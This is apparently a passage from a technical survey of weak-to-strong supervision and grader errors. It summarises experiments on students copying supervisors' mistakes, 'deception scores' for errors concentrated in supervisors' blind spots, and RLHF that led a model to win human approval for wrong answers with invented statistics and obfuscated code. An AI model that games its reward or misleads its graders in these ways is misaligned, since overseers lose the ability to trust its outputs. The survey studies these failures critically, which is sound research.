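$G$ stands for right answers, $H$ for accepted wrong ones and $N$ for rejected ones. Each $s$ is the direction in parameter space that most increases the log-probability of its group, and $h$ is the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong. The first term is positive when the changes that favor right answers over rejected ones also favor accepted wrong answers over right ones. The second is never negative and grows with $h$, so accepted errors spread more easily as they become more common. In simulations, the policy's correctness rose throughout when $h$ started at 0.1, rose and then fell when it started at 0.3, and fell from the beginning when it started at 0.5.

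Sharing parameters between questions is what separates question-tied from answer-tied errors. Suppose a fraction $u$ of questions accept the same wrong answer, the policy writes it equally often on all of them, and each update carries over equally to every other question. On questions that accept the answer, its reward is $1-V$ above average. On the rest it is $V$ below average. The net push is

$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

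Training thus has a net downward effect on an answer accepted on one question in 64 once the average reward passes 1.6%, because the answer is penalized on the other 63. An answer accepted on every question is pushed up until the reward reaches its maximum. The expression does not include the grader's overall false-positive rate.

Li and colleagues tested this with a very small network that learned to multiply single digits. Each of 64 questions accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, so the false-positive rate was always the same, and the experiment varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the network's accepted answers were wrong. When each question had its own wrong answer, this share fell to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97%. When all 64 questions had the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% and accuracy at 84%, with large differences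 between runs. At three times the learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points when all questions had the same wrong answer, but still fell when each had its own. When each question had its own copy of the network, the number of questions sharing a wrong answer no longer made a difference.

In a further test, the network began with both kinds of error, and Li and colleagues repaired the grader in two ways. Although both repairs removed the same number of errors, removing the shared error led to higher accuracy than removing the question-tied errors, by 8 points at the lower learning rate and 38 points at the higher one.

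The contrast between the two kinds of error is better supported than the exact threshold. Li and colleagues found that the effects that the $u-V$ formula omits were about as large as the one it describes, and at the highest learning rates even question-tied errors spread. They planted the errors in a network of about 100,000 parameters whose answers were two digits long. In a language model, an answer-tied error is more likely to be a style of writing than an identical string, and nobody has yet measured $u$ for such an error.

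### Errors that speed up learning

Shang and colleagues prove that a grader can teach a task faster by scoring a mediocre answer too low. Training pushes up an answer's probability in proportion to how common the answer already is and how far its reward is above the average. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has 0.8 and 30%, and all the others have −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the push on the mediocre answer is 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37, and the push on the best one is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014. The policy therefore moves almost entirely to the mediocre answer. The average reward is then close to 0.8, and the best answer is so rare that it gets almost no push. If the grader wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, its push is slightly negative and the best answer grows from the start.

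The theorem compares training on the true reward with training on a reward that is identical except that it gives the mediocre answer the minimum score. If the best answer's starting probability is small enough, the first takes longer than the second by any amount one cares to name. The proof needs several conditions:

- The mediocre answer must earn more than the policy's starting average, and every other answer except the best must earn less.
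- The best answer must start out much rarer than the mediocre one, but not impossible.
- There is a single question, each answer has its own independent logit, and training follows the exact gradient instead of an estimate from samples.

The third condition is the furthest from real training. When answers share parameters, a mediocre answer that resembles the best one may lead the policy toward the best one, and penalizing the mediocre answer could remove that useful step. If the two answers pull the parameters in opposite directions, the policy is harder to move away from the mediocre answer than the theorem describes.

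By the same mechanism, a bad answer that gets a middling score can stall training even if the best answer scores higher, provided the bad one is much more common at the start. A weak grader that gives some credit to anything plausible could cause this without ever ranking a wrong answer first. Other errors make little difference, such as too low a score for an answer that was already below average, or any score for an answer that the policy almost never writes. However, the proof for rare answers only covers short training, because the starting probability it allows shrinks exponentially with training time.

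Shang and colleagues looked for the effect in Qwen3-1.7B, a language model they trained with GRPO to follow two instructions at once. One grader gave half credit for each instruction followed, and the other gave credit only for both. When the untrained model followed one instruction much more often than the other, half credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing credit could teach it both. When it followed the two about equally often, either grader tended to teach it both. There were exceptions, including cases with very unequal starting rates where half credit taught both instructions quickly and all-or-nothing credit failed.

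## Experiments in which strong students outperform weak labels

In theory, a strong student trained on fixed labels can either correct its supervisor's errors or copy them. Burns and colleagues ran the first experiments on which of the two happens with large language models, and later studies have mostly reused their design.

### The OpenAI experiments

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and shared its general architecture and pretraining data, but the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" model was a small member of this family, not GPT-2 itself.

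For each task, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They fine-tuned a larger model, the strong student, on those weak labels. They fine-tuned a second copy of the larger model on correct labels to set the ceiling for the PGR. They checked students against correct labels many times while developing their methods, which could have biased the choice of method, so they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of development.

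There were three groups of tasks. The first was 22 public language datasets on subjects such as science, grammar, sentiment and ethics, which the researchers turned into balanced yes-or-no questions, so that guessing scores 50%. The second was chess puzzles, where the model reads the moves played so far and has to write the best next one. The third was reward modeling, in which the model predicts which of two replies in a ChatGPT conversation a person preferred. With plain fine-tuning on the weak labels, the results were:

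| Task | PGR | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language classification | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 when the gap in size is small | Falls |
| Reward modeling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Rises little or not at all |

The chess figures overstate the benefit of the weak supervision. The pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so the larger models could already solve many puzzles without fine-tuning. Some students with much weaker supervisors performed worse than the same model had before fine-tuning. PGR compares the student only with its supervisor and the ceiling, so it can be positive even when fine-tuning has made the student worse.

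Reward modeling, the task closest to how companies train assistants, had by far the weakest result. For example, if a supervisor picks the preferred reply 62% of the time and the ceiling model 72%, a PGR of 0.1 means that the student reaches 63%, which is too small an improvement to matter much. Burns and colleagues took the weak result as evidence that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to models much more capable than people. They could not explain why reward modeling did so much worse than classification, and listed it as an open question.

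### Letting the student trust itself

Burns and colleagues tried several ways to raise the PGR. The most successful was the auxiliary confidence loss, which mixes the student's own opinion into its training labels. Let $w$ be the probability the supervisor gives to "correct", and let $h$ be the student's current verdict, rounded to 1 for "correct" or 0 for "incorrect". The student then trains on the target

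$$(1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,h$$

Suppose the supervisor gives the flawed median program a 0.9 probability of being correct, and the student gives it 0.1. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student toward 0.9. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.225$, so the student can still classify the program as incorrect.

The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore learns the task mostly from the supervisor at first, and its own predictions count for more later. The rounding cutoff makes exactly half of each batch count as "correct". This suits balanced yes-or-no questions but isn't practical for tasks with many possible answers.

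With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It was a little worse than plain fine-tuning for small students. It also had little effect or hurt performance when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor, and on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels.

The failures with small gaps make sense because the loss reinforces the student's existing predictions. If the student gives a buggy program a 0.9 probability of being correct and the supervisor rightly gives it 0.1, the target becomes 0.775 and the student mostly keeps its mistake. The method therefore depends on the student being right more often than the supervisor when they disagree, which is more likely when the capability gap is large.

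### Smaller steps and unlabeled text

On chess, PGR fell as the gap between supervisor and student grew, so Burns and colleagues tried crossing the gap in stages. In this method, called bootstrapping, the smallest model labels puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which then labels new puzzles for a larger one still. They used two intermediate models before the final student. Accuracy kept rising with the student's size, whereas with plain fine-tuning it had flattened out. Bootstrapping brought only small gains on the language datasets and none on reward modeling. In those tasks PGR hadn't fallen as the gap grew, so smaller steps had little to improve.

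For reward modeling, the student instead began by learning to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate replies, including the bad ones, without seeing which replies people preferred. It then trained on the weak labels. This generative fine-tuning raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, even though the ceiling model got the same extra training. Also stopping training when accuracy on correct labels was highest brought the PGR to 0.3 to 0.4, but a developer without such labels couldn't do this.

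Even that best case recovers less than half of the gap, and it may overstate how well weak supervision works. Some of the replies could have come from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned something about good replies from their text that a weak supervisor could not have taught it.

### Which errors the students copied

Under plain fine-tuning, students often agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were correct, so they must have copied some errors. Larger students copied fewer errors, which is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit any set of labels. Agreement fell with student size in all three groups of tasks, and on the language datasets it fell most clearly on the questions that the supervisor got wrong.

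Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models find it hard to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when there is little fine-tuning data. The amount of data may matter, because Zeinalpour and Najafi cite evidence from other language models that the student's gain over its supervisor disappears when the supervisor labels enough examples. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the confidence loss further reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few cases, the student matched the correct answers more closely than it matched the supervisor's answers.

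To see how much depends on the kind of error, the researchers built supervisors whose errors they controlled. They took the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for a set of science questions, and trained simple linear classifiers on them. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used more, so the student could always reproduce the supervisor exactly. They compared three kinds of labels:

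- When the labels came straight from the supervisor, every error was simulable. The student barely improved on the supervisor, and agreed with it far more often than the supervisor was right.
- When the researchers instead took the correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the errors followed no pattern. The student became much more accurate than its labels.
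- When they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features, the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy. It removed the random errors and kept the simulable ones.

The labels in the first two tests were equally accurate, so the difference in outcome came entirely from the pattern of the errors. Burns and colleagues also found that PGR varied widely on the language datasets when they kept the error rate fixed and changed only which labels were wrong. When the longest texts were mislabeled, which is an easy pattern to pick up, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. When the wrong labels were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

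The most extreme test made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every question stating the supervisor's label. The average PGR of plain fine-tuning fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05, although several tasks still showed a real gain. So the confidence loss offers little protection when a student can easily predict its supervisor's labels.

Another test suggests that students learn more from weak labels than their answers show. On some of the language datasets, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the strong model's features. Before any fine-tuning of the model, the classifier scored 72% on average. After they fine-tuned the model on weak labels, a classifier trained the same way scored 78%, noticeably better than the model's own answers. Fully fine-tuning the model on correct labels gave 82%. The weak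 labels had made right and wrong answers easier to tell apart in the model's features, even where its final answers still followed the supervisor.

### Supervisors whose errors differ from the student's

If students copy errors that come easily to them, a supervisor whose errors resemble the student's own should be a worse teacher. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this. They first needed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy, since two very accurate models will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure is

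$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. (The full version uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top answers.) Suppose a supervisor is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and a student on 75%. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 60% of questions because both are right and on another 5% because both are wrong. If they actually agree on 79%, then $\kappa = (0.79 - 0.65)/0.35 = 0.4$.

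Goel and colleagues paired four open models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three of 7 to 9 billion, and trained the larger ones with the confidence loss on 15 of the language datasets. They measured the similarity of each pair before the student saw any weak labels. Students gained less when they were more similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflects the gap in accuracy between the two models. Controlling for that gap weakened the correlation to −0.35, which accounts for only about an eighth of the remaining variation. The correlation is still statistically significant, so a developer can use similarity to learn something about how well weak supervision will work before doing any training.

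These experiments also suggest that weak labels teach the student as well as elicit knowledge it already has. Before training, the strong models averaged 75.1%, below the fine-tuned weak supervisors' 79.2%. After training on the weak labels, the students averaged 82.5%, compared with 86.3% for strong models trained on correct labels. These averages correspond to a PGR of about 0.46.

Goel and colleagues then looked at the questions that only one of the supervisor and the ceiling model answered correctly. The student was right on 71.9% of those the ceiling model got right and 42.2% of those the supervisor got right. The researchers attribute all of the 42.2% to knowledge the student took from the supervisor. This is probably an overestimate, because two training runs of the same model often disagree on hard questions, so the student would have answered some of these correctly without the supervisor's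 help.

Theory gives some support to the link with similarity. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) shows, in a mathematical model of data with misleading features, that the student gains more the less it resembles its teacher. But a supervisor's errors do no harm if the student would not have learned them. Li and Cai show that a developer who combines several supervisors to make the labels as accurate as possible may nearly discard one that makes large errors the student would have filtered out. The resulting combination can be far from the best one.

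The evidence from Goel and colleagues is also only a correlation. Showing that similarity causes the smaller gain would require making one model less similar to another without changing its ability, which they consider an unsolved problem.

They found a second reason for concern when they compared 130 language models with others of about the same ability from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more their errors overlapped. If that continues, models will learn less from each other. But the comparison doesn't show whether weak models' errors are becoming more like those of much stronger models, which is the relevant question for weak supervision.

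When nine models judged free-form answers from 39 models without an answer key, every judge gave higher scores to models similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. A judge that shares a policy's misconceptions is likely to accept the wrong answers those misconceptions produce.

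### Replications on open models

The basic result has held up on open-weight models. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B, and the student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where the models weren't already near perfect. The confidence loss did better than plain fine-tuning on 16 of the 21, but the average improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance. This fits the original results, in which the confidence loss did little for models of this size. EleutherAI also tried retraining a fresh student on the first student's labels, and dropping weak labels that disagreed with a simple classifier built on the student's features, but neither helped consistently.

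*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) also found only a slight benefit from the confidence loss. Changing the main penalty to reverse cross-entropy, which weights it by the student's probabilities instead of the supervisor's, worked more consistently. If the student gives the flawed median program a probability of 0.1 and the supervisor gives it 0.9, ordinary cross-entropy pushes the student's logit up with a strength of 0.8, and the reverse version with a strength of about 0.2. Reverse cross-entropy therefore pushes a student that confidently disagrees with its supervisor less strongly toward the supervisor's answer.

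Whether a student outperforms its weak supervisor depends heavily on how much the student learned in pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tests 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at successive points during pretraining. The researchers trained each snapshot to predict which replies were more helpful or harmless, using labels from a 1-billion-parameter model of the same family. Early snapshots, such as the first 15 of Pythia, failed to beat the supervisor. Later snapshots beat it, but the gain eventually leveled off.

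Snapshots did best when a linear classifier could most easily read off the right answer, and for Pythia on harmlessness this accounted for about 90% of the variation in performance. But the students in these experiments were themselves linear classifiers on frozen features, so a close relationship is unsurprising. The experiments show that weak labels work only after pretraining has built the right features, and they provide less evidence about what happens when fine-tuning changes the whole model.

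Predicting human preferences has remained difficult. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand for a student from the newer Qwen3 family and reached a PGR of only 0.23 on chat preferences.

### How far the results apply to human supervisors

Burns and colleagues point out that their experiments may be easier than the problem they stand in for, people supervising more capable models, because a small model's errors may be harder to imitate than a person's. Language models learn in pretraining to predict what people write, including their mistakes, so a very capable model would probably find it easy to predict what a human reviewer will say. The pretraining of the students in these experiments did not prepare them to predict the errors of small language models.

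The finding that larger students copy less is encouraging, but it concerns the errors of small models, so it doesn't show whether the trend holds for human errors. The test that included the supervisor's verdict in the question suggests what would happen if human errors were just as easy to predict. Burns and colleagues proposed checking with human labelers who are much less capable than the model, such as third-grade children.

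The second problem is that the students may already have seen the task done well. Their pretraining data came largely from people and very likely contained questions much like the simple science questions in the test. For the largest models, five worked examples in the prompt did about as well as full fine-tuning on many of the language datasets, so the models had little left to learn from fine-tuning. A future model might have abilities that no person has demonstrated in writing, and those could be harder to draw out.

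Burns and colleagues responded to this with an image experiment. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs for two versions of DINO, a model that learns from images without labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The smaller student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the larger one 64.2% against 74.9%, for PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42. So a student can improve on weak labels without having seen anyone do the task. But people recognize objects in photographs well, so the result doesn't show that a weak supervisor could draw out an ability that people lack.

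These experiments all measure how well fixed labels bring out abilities that the student has mostly acquired already, and none gives the student a chance to exploit the supervisor's errors. Reward modeling is the clearest example. Burns and colleagues measured how often their students picked the better of two existing replies, but left training a policy against a student's scores to future work. A reward model that is right about 95% of ordinary pairs could still be wrong about most of the replies that a policy learns to write when it is trained to score highly.

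## Experiments in which strong students go wrong where the supervisor is ignorant

Most experiments so far scored students on their average over the test questions. An average can rise while the answers nobody can check get worse. Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 programs. The reviewer understands 700 of them and gets 90% of those right, then guesses on the other 300 and gets half right, for a total of 780. A student that gets 95% right on the first group and 40% on the second scores 785. The student outperforms its supervisor and has a positive PGR, but it does worse than a coin flip on the programs the supervisor doesn't understand. Several studies have kept the weak-label design and looked for this kind of harm.

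### A second goal that conflicts with the supervisor's

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, asked what a student gives up when it must satisfy both a weak supervisor and a conflicting goal. The supervisor's task was harmlessness, which meant picking the less harmful of two replies to a prompt. The team trained the weak models on 4,000 correctly labelled examples, had them label another 4,000, and kept 4,000 more for testing. The models ranged from the smallest GPT-2 to OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta.

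Yang and colleagues count a pair of replies as known to a model if the model gives the correct choice a probability of at least 0.75, and as unknown otherwise. They sorted the test pairs this way for the weak model and for a copy of the strong model, both trained on correct labels. The supervisor's blind spot is the set of pairs known to the strong copy but unknown to the weak model.

They then trained each student in three ways:

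- With no conflict, the student learned only from the weak labels.
- With explicit conflict, training also pushed the student further toward the harmful reply whenever it already favored that reply.
- With implicit conflict, the student also trained on 4,000 correctly labeled pairs about helpfulness, which sometimes pulls against harmlessness.

The conflict makes the student lose some pairs that it would otherwise have got right. The "deception score" is the share of these losses that fall in the blind spot:

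$$\text{deception score} = \frac{\text{lost pairs in the blind spot}}{\text{all lost pairs}}$$

If the conflict costs a student 200 pairs and 60 of them are in the blind spot, the score is 0.3.

All the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. The score rose as the student got stronger and fell as the supervisor got stronger. Most students still beat their supervisors on harmlessness overall, sometimes even with the conflict.

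The pattern was the same when the researchers trained the language models directly on the supervisor's preferences between replies, without information about how confident the supervisor was. It also held for Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. In these experiments, however, many students did no better than their supervisors. Each result also comes from a single training run, so small differences between scores are unreliable.

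### Whether the students deceived anyone

Yang and colleagues write that strong students tend to deceive their supervisors by "intentionally producing misaligned behaviors" where the supervisor is ignorant. Their score measures only where the losses fall, so it would be above zero even if the conflict flipped pairs at random. It would also grow with the capability gap, because the blind spot is larger when the student is stronger or the supervisor weaker. The researchers used the largest GPT-2 as the supervisor to check whether the larger blind spot explained the growth. The score grew faster than the blind spot, and they concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

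A more ordinary explanation is that where the supervisor is unsure, its labels leave the student unsure too, so a small push is enough to change the student's answer. In one example, where a user asks how to steal electricity, the weak model gave the harmless reply a probability of 0.43. The strong model gave it 0.99 when trained on correct labels, which the student never had. The student gave it 0.53 after training on weak labels alone, and 0.30 when training also included the helpfulness data. That is a drop of 0.97 on the logit scale, and the same drop would take a probability of 0.90 to 0.77, which still counts as correct. So the losses would be concentrated in the blind spot even if the second goal pushed equally hard on every pair.

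This could also explain why the score grew more than the blind spot. Suppose the supervisor doesn't know half of the test pairs, and 90% of the losses fall among them because the student is unsure there. If the strong copy knows a fifth of these pairs, the blind spot is 10% of the test and the score is about 0.18. If a stronger copy knows two fifths, the blind spot grows by 10 points and the score by 18, although the student is no more inclined to deceive.

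The design of the explicit conflict directs the harm to cases where the supervisor is ignorant, because its extra push applies only to pairs the student is currently getting wrong. These will mostly be pairs where the supervisor's label was wrong or close to even.

Deception would also require the student to answer differently because the supervisor can't tell. But the labels here were fixed, so nothing in training rewarded the student for hiding an error.

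Yang and colleagues suspected that students were inferring the limits of the supervisor's knowledge from its wrong labels, so they removed every training pair on which the supervisor gave the correct reply a probability below 0.75. The scores didn't fall, which they took as a sign that the student learns what the supervisor doesn't know through some deeper mechanism. But the filter also removed all the weak labels on pairs like those in the blind spot, so the student had even less training to keep its answers there from changing. A better test would compare pairs inside and outside the blind spot on which the student was equally confident before the conflict. If the pairs inside still flipped more often, the student's uncertainty could not be the whole explanation.

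The researchers also looked for spontaneous deception by comparing students trained only on weak labels with strong models trained on correct ones. Many of the students' extra errors were in the blind spot, and that share rose with the capability gap. But the supervisor's labels are also worst there, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate deception from the effect of learning from wrong labels.

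The evidence therefore supports conclusions about where the damage occurs, but not about the student's aims. This is still a practical problem, because a developer who adds a second objective to weak supervision should expect many of the losses to occur where the supervisor won't notice them. Bootstrapping through an intermediate model consistently lowered the scores, but not by much. Giving less weight to the supervisor's low-confidence labels helped little.

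### Students that are confidently wrong

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for a narrower kind of error, in which the student is confident and wrong while the supervisor is unsure. Llama 3.2 3B supervised Llama 3.1 8B on PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, two public datasets of replies that people had compared for safety. The researchers trained each model either by fine-tuning on the preferred replies or by reinforcement learning against a reward model, which for the student had learned from the weak supervisor's labels.

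An error counts as a blind-spot error if the student scores the correct reply below 0.25 and the supervisor scores it between 0.25 and 0.75. The table shows blind-spot errors as a share of all the student's errors.

| Supervisor's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
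| Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

The share was higher in all four comparisons when the student was trained with reinforcement learning. Which supervisor was worse for such a student varied by dataset, so the blind spot doesn't depend on the student alone.

But the students were wrong on between 2,339 and 2,802 of the 5,000 test pairs, about as often as a coin flip would be. This may be because the study measures confidence by comparing how likely the model is to write each reply, averaged over the words, and a model can be likely to write a harmful reply without judging it to be the better one. The students never showed that they knew more than their supervisors, so the results provide little evidence about how a strong student's knowledge goes wrong where its supervisor is ignorant. They do suggest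 that reinforcement learning made the students' preferences between replies more extreme without making them reliably more accurate.

The 45.7% result also conflicts with that student's reported mean score of 0.502 and standard deviation of 0.117. It implies that more than a fifth of the student's 5,000 scores were below 0.25, but that mean and standard deviation allow at most 18%. The study lists a standard deviation of 0.291 for a different student, which would fit, so two rows may have been swapped.

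Osooli and colleagues propose the variance of the student's confidence as an early warning sign. Across the eight combinations of training method and dataset, its rank correlation with the share of blind-spot errors was 0.93, or 0.89 without the most extreme case. Part of this correlation follows from how blind-spot errors are defined, because a student whose scores all lie between 0.25 and 0.75 can't make one. They call the correlation exploratory and did not test whether reducing the variance reduces the errors. They also use the word "deception", but say that their metric is not a "definitive proof of strategic intent".

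### Preferences of a kind the supervisor never learned

A supervisor can also be ignorant because it learned from one kind of data and the student later faces another. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one dataset of human or AI preferences and tested them on others in the same broad category. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, with a small supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student from each of the Llama and Qwen families. This is how the Llama models did after training on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset:

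| Tested on | Supervisor | Student | Strong model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 63.9% | 68.7% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 53.0% | 54.4% | 61.0% |

A developer who tested this student only on HelpSteer3 would conclude that it was a slightly better reward model than its supervisor. But the student did little better than guessing on Anthropic's helpfulness data, while the same strong model reached 72.6% after training on correct labels from that dataset.

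With plain training on weak labels, students beat their supervisors by more on new data than on familiar data, although the paper's title suggests that their advantage disappears on new data. They beat their supervisors in 9 of 12 tests on familiar data, by 1.2 points on average over all 12, and in 22 of 24 tests on new data, by an average of 2.4 points. The students' accuracy fell from about 79% on familiar data to 74% on new data, but their supervisors' fell further.

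Le and colleagues' breakdown of the performance loss supports the same conclusion. On new data, students trained on weak labels scored 6.4 points below strong models trained on correct labels from the new dataset. Strong models trained on correct labels from the old dataset already scored 5.2 points below that benchmark, so the weak labels added only about 1.2 points to the gap. On familiar data, weak labels lowered scores by almost the same amount, 1.0 points. Most of the failure on new data therefore comes from the ordinary difficulty of moving between datasets and would have remained even with a perfect supervisor.

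The datasets also differ in several ways. HelpSteer3 prompts average 565 tokens, while Anthropic Helpful prompts average 162. People labeled HelpSteer3, and GPT-4 rated the replies in UltraFeedback. Some apparent student errors may reflect a different idea of what counts as a good reply.

The training method mattered for some students. With the confidence loss from Burns and colleagues, the Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF had a PGR of about 15, because its supervisor and the ceiling model were only 0.08 points apart. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, the same student was 0.4 points less accurate than its supervisor.

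Le and colleagues suspected that training on weak labels was overwriting useful features from pretraining, the risk Moniri and Hassani describe in theory. They added a penalty for moving the student's final-layer features away from those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. The penalty reduced the extra loss from weak labels on new data from 1.2 points to 0.2, but couldn't remove the 5.2 points that came from the change of dataset. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with the penalty was still 2.6 points worse than its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful.

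### When the supervisor labels unfamiliar data

The supervisors in that study labeled the kind of data they had learned from, but Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, had supervisors label data unlike anything in their training. An image classifier trained on ordinary photographs labeled photographs distorted in 19 different ways. For 11 of the 19 distortions, the student trained on its labels was less accurate than the classifier itself, so the failure shows even in average accuracy.

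*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* mathematically analyzes one such mismatch, in which some group of examples is rare. If the group makes up the same share of the supervisor's training data and of the data it labels, the student always gains, given enough labels. If the shares differ, the gain shrinks with the square of the difference and can disappear. For example, if a reviewer learned on programs of which 5% were concurrent, labeling a batch in which 25% are concurrent would reduce the gain four times as much as labeling one with 15%.

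Jeon and colleagues' remedy is to train several weak supervisors that differ only in their random starting point, and to let the student learn how much weight to give each one, starting with the examples on which they all agree. The student usually ended up giving the most weight to the supervisor that was best on the unfamiliar data, although it had no correct labels. This helps when at least one supervisor does well on that data. But Li and Cai show that disagreements between supervisors reveal only how their errors differ. To find an error that all the supervisors share, the developer needs correct labels for some of the examples where they make it.

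## Experiments with human graders

The experiments so far used models as supervisors. Wen and colleagues instead used about 150 hours of human grading to test whether ordinary RLHF teaches a policy to convince people that its wrong answers are correct.

### Two tasks and three rewards

In the reading task, the policy answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) from the public QuALITY dataset. The researchers kept two answers per question, the right one and the most popular wrong one, and the policy had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, it wrote Python solutions to algorithmic problems from the APPS dataset, which average 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

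Both starting models had 7 billion parameters. Llama-2-7B learned the reading task from 531 example answers with arguments, and Deepseek-Coder-7B learned the programming task from about 2,100 problems with reference solutions. Reinforcement learning then used three proxy rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model predicted the verdicts that people had given on answers and arguments in an earlier study, where they had no time limit.
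- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from about 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' replies to their own prompts.
- For programming, a program earned full reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. There was too little human data to train a reward model.

The two-test reward imitates how people check programs. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, close to the 0.63 between different people's judgments. The full set of tests had a correlation of only 0.49 with human judgments, so the two-test reward predicted people's approval better than correctness did.

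The people who graded the final outputs took no part in the training. For the reading task, thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to grade each answer. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to grade each program and could write and run their own tests. Each task covered 250 questions, with outputs from the models before and after training. The graders did not know which model had written each output, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

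### More approval for wrong answers

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming, two easy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Up 6.0 points | Up 9.4 points | Up 14.3 points |
| Correctness | Barely changed | Barely changed | Barely changed |
| Share of human verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

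The false positive rate covers only the questions the model got wrong both before and after training. After training with the task-specific reward, the graders did worse than chance.

If we assume correctness didn't change, we can estimate how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Approving one more wrong answer then adds a grading error, and approving one more right answer removes one. In programming, approvals rose by 14.3 points and grading errors by 14.4, so practically all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the general reading reward, about 8 of the 9 extra points went to wrong answers. With the task-specific reading reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approvals of right answers fell by about 5.

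Error rates rose for most graders in every condition: 71% and 76% of the people in the two reading conditions and 90% of the programmers, although with only ten programmers that last result is barely significant (p = 0.049). The graders didn't put less effort into checking the trained model's answers. On the reading tasks they used the full three minutes for both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

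Wen and colleagues read the outputs to see what training had changed. On the reading task, both models invented evidence, but the starting model's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model stuck to its answer and supported it with plausible material. Asked about the effects of open-access publishing, it backed the wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the grader cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

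In programming, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a grader wrote. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of a grader's tests, even though training had never used those tests. Its code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled branching, so the graders had to rely on their tests. In one case, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full test set and the trained model's passed only 26.8%, but the grader caught the bug in the starting model's program because its structure was clear.

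These errors were also hard to detect from the model's internal activations. Researchers had deliberately trained another model to write bad programs, and a classifier using that model's activations scored 99.3% at spotting them, where guessing scores 50%. A similar classifier did hardly better than guessing on the RLHF-trained programming model.

### The control with a correct reward

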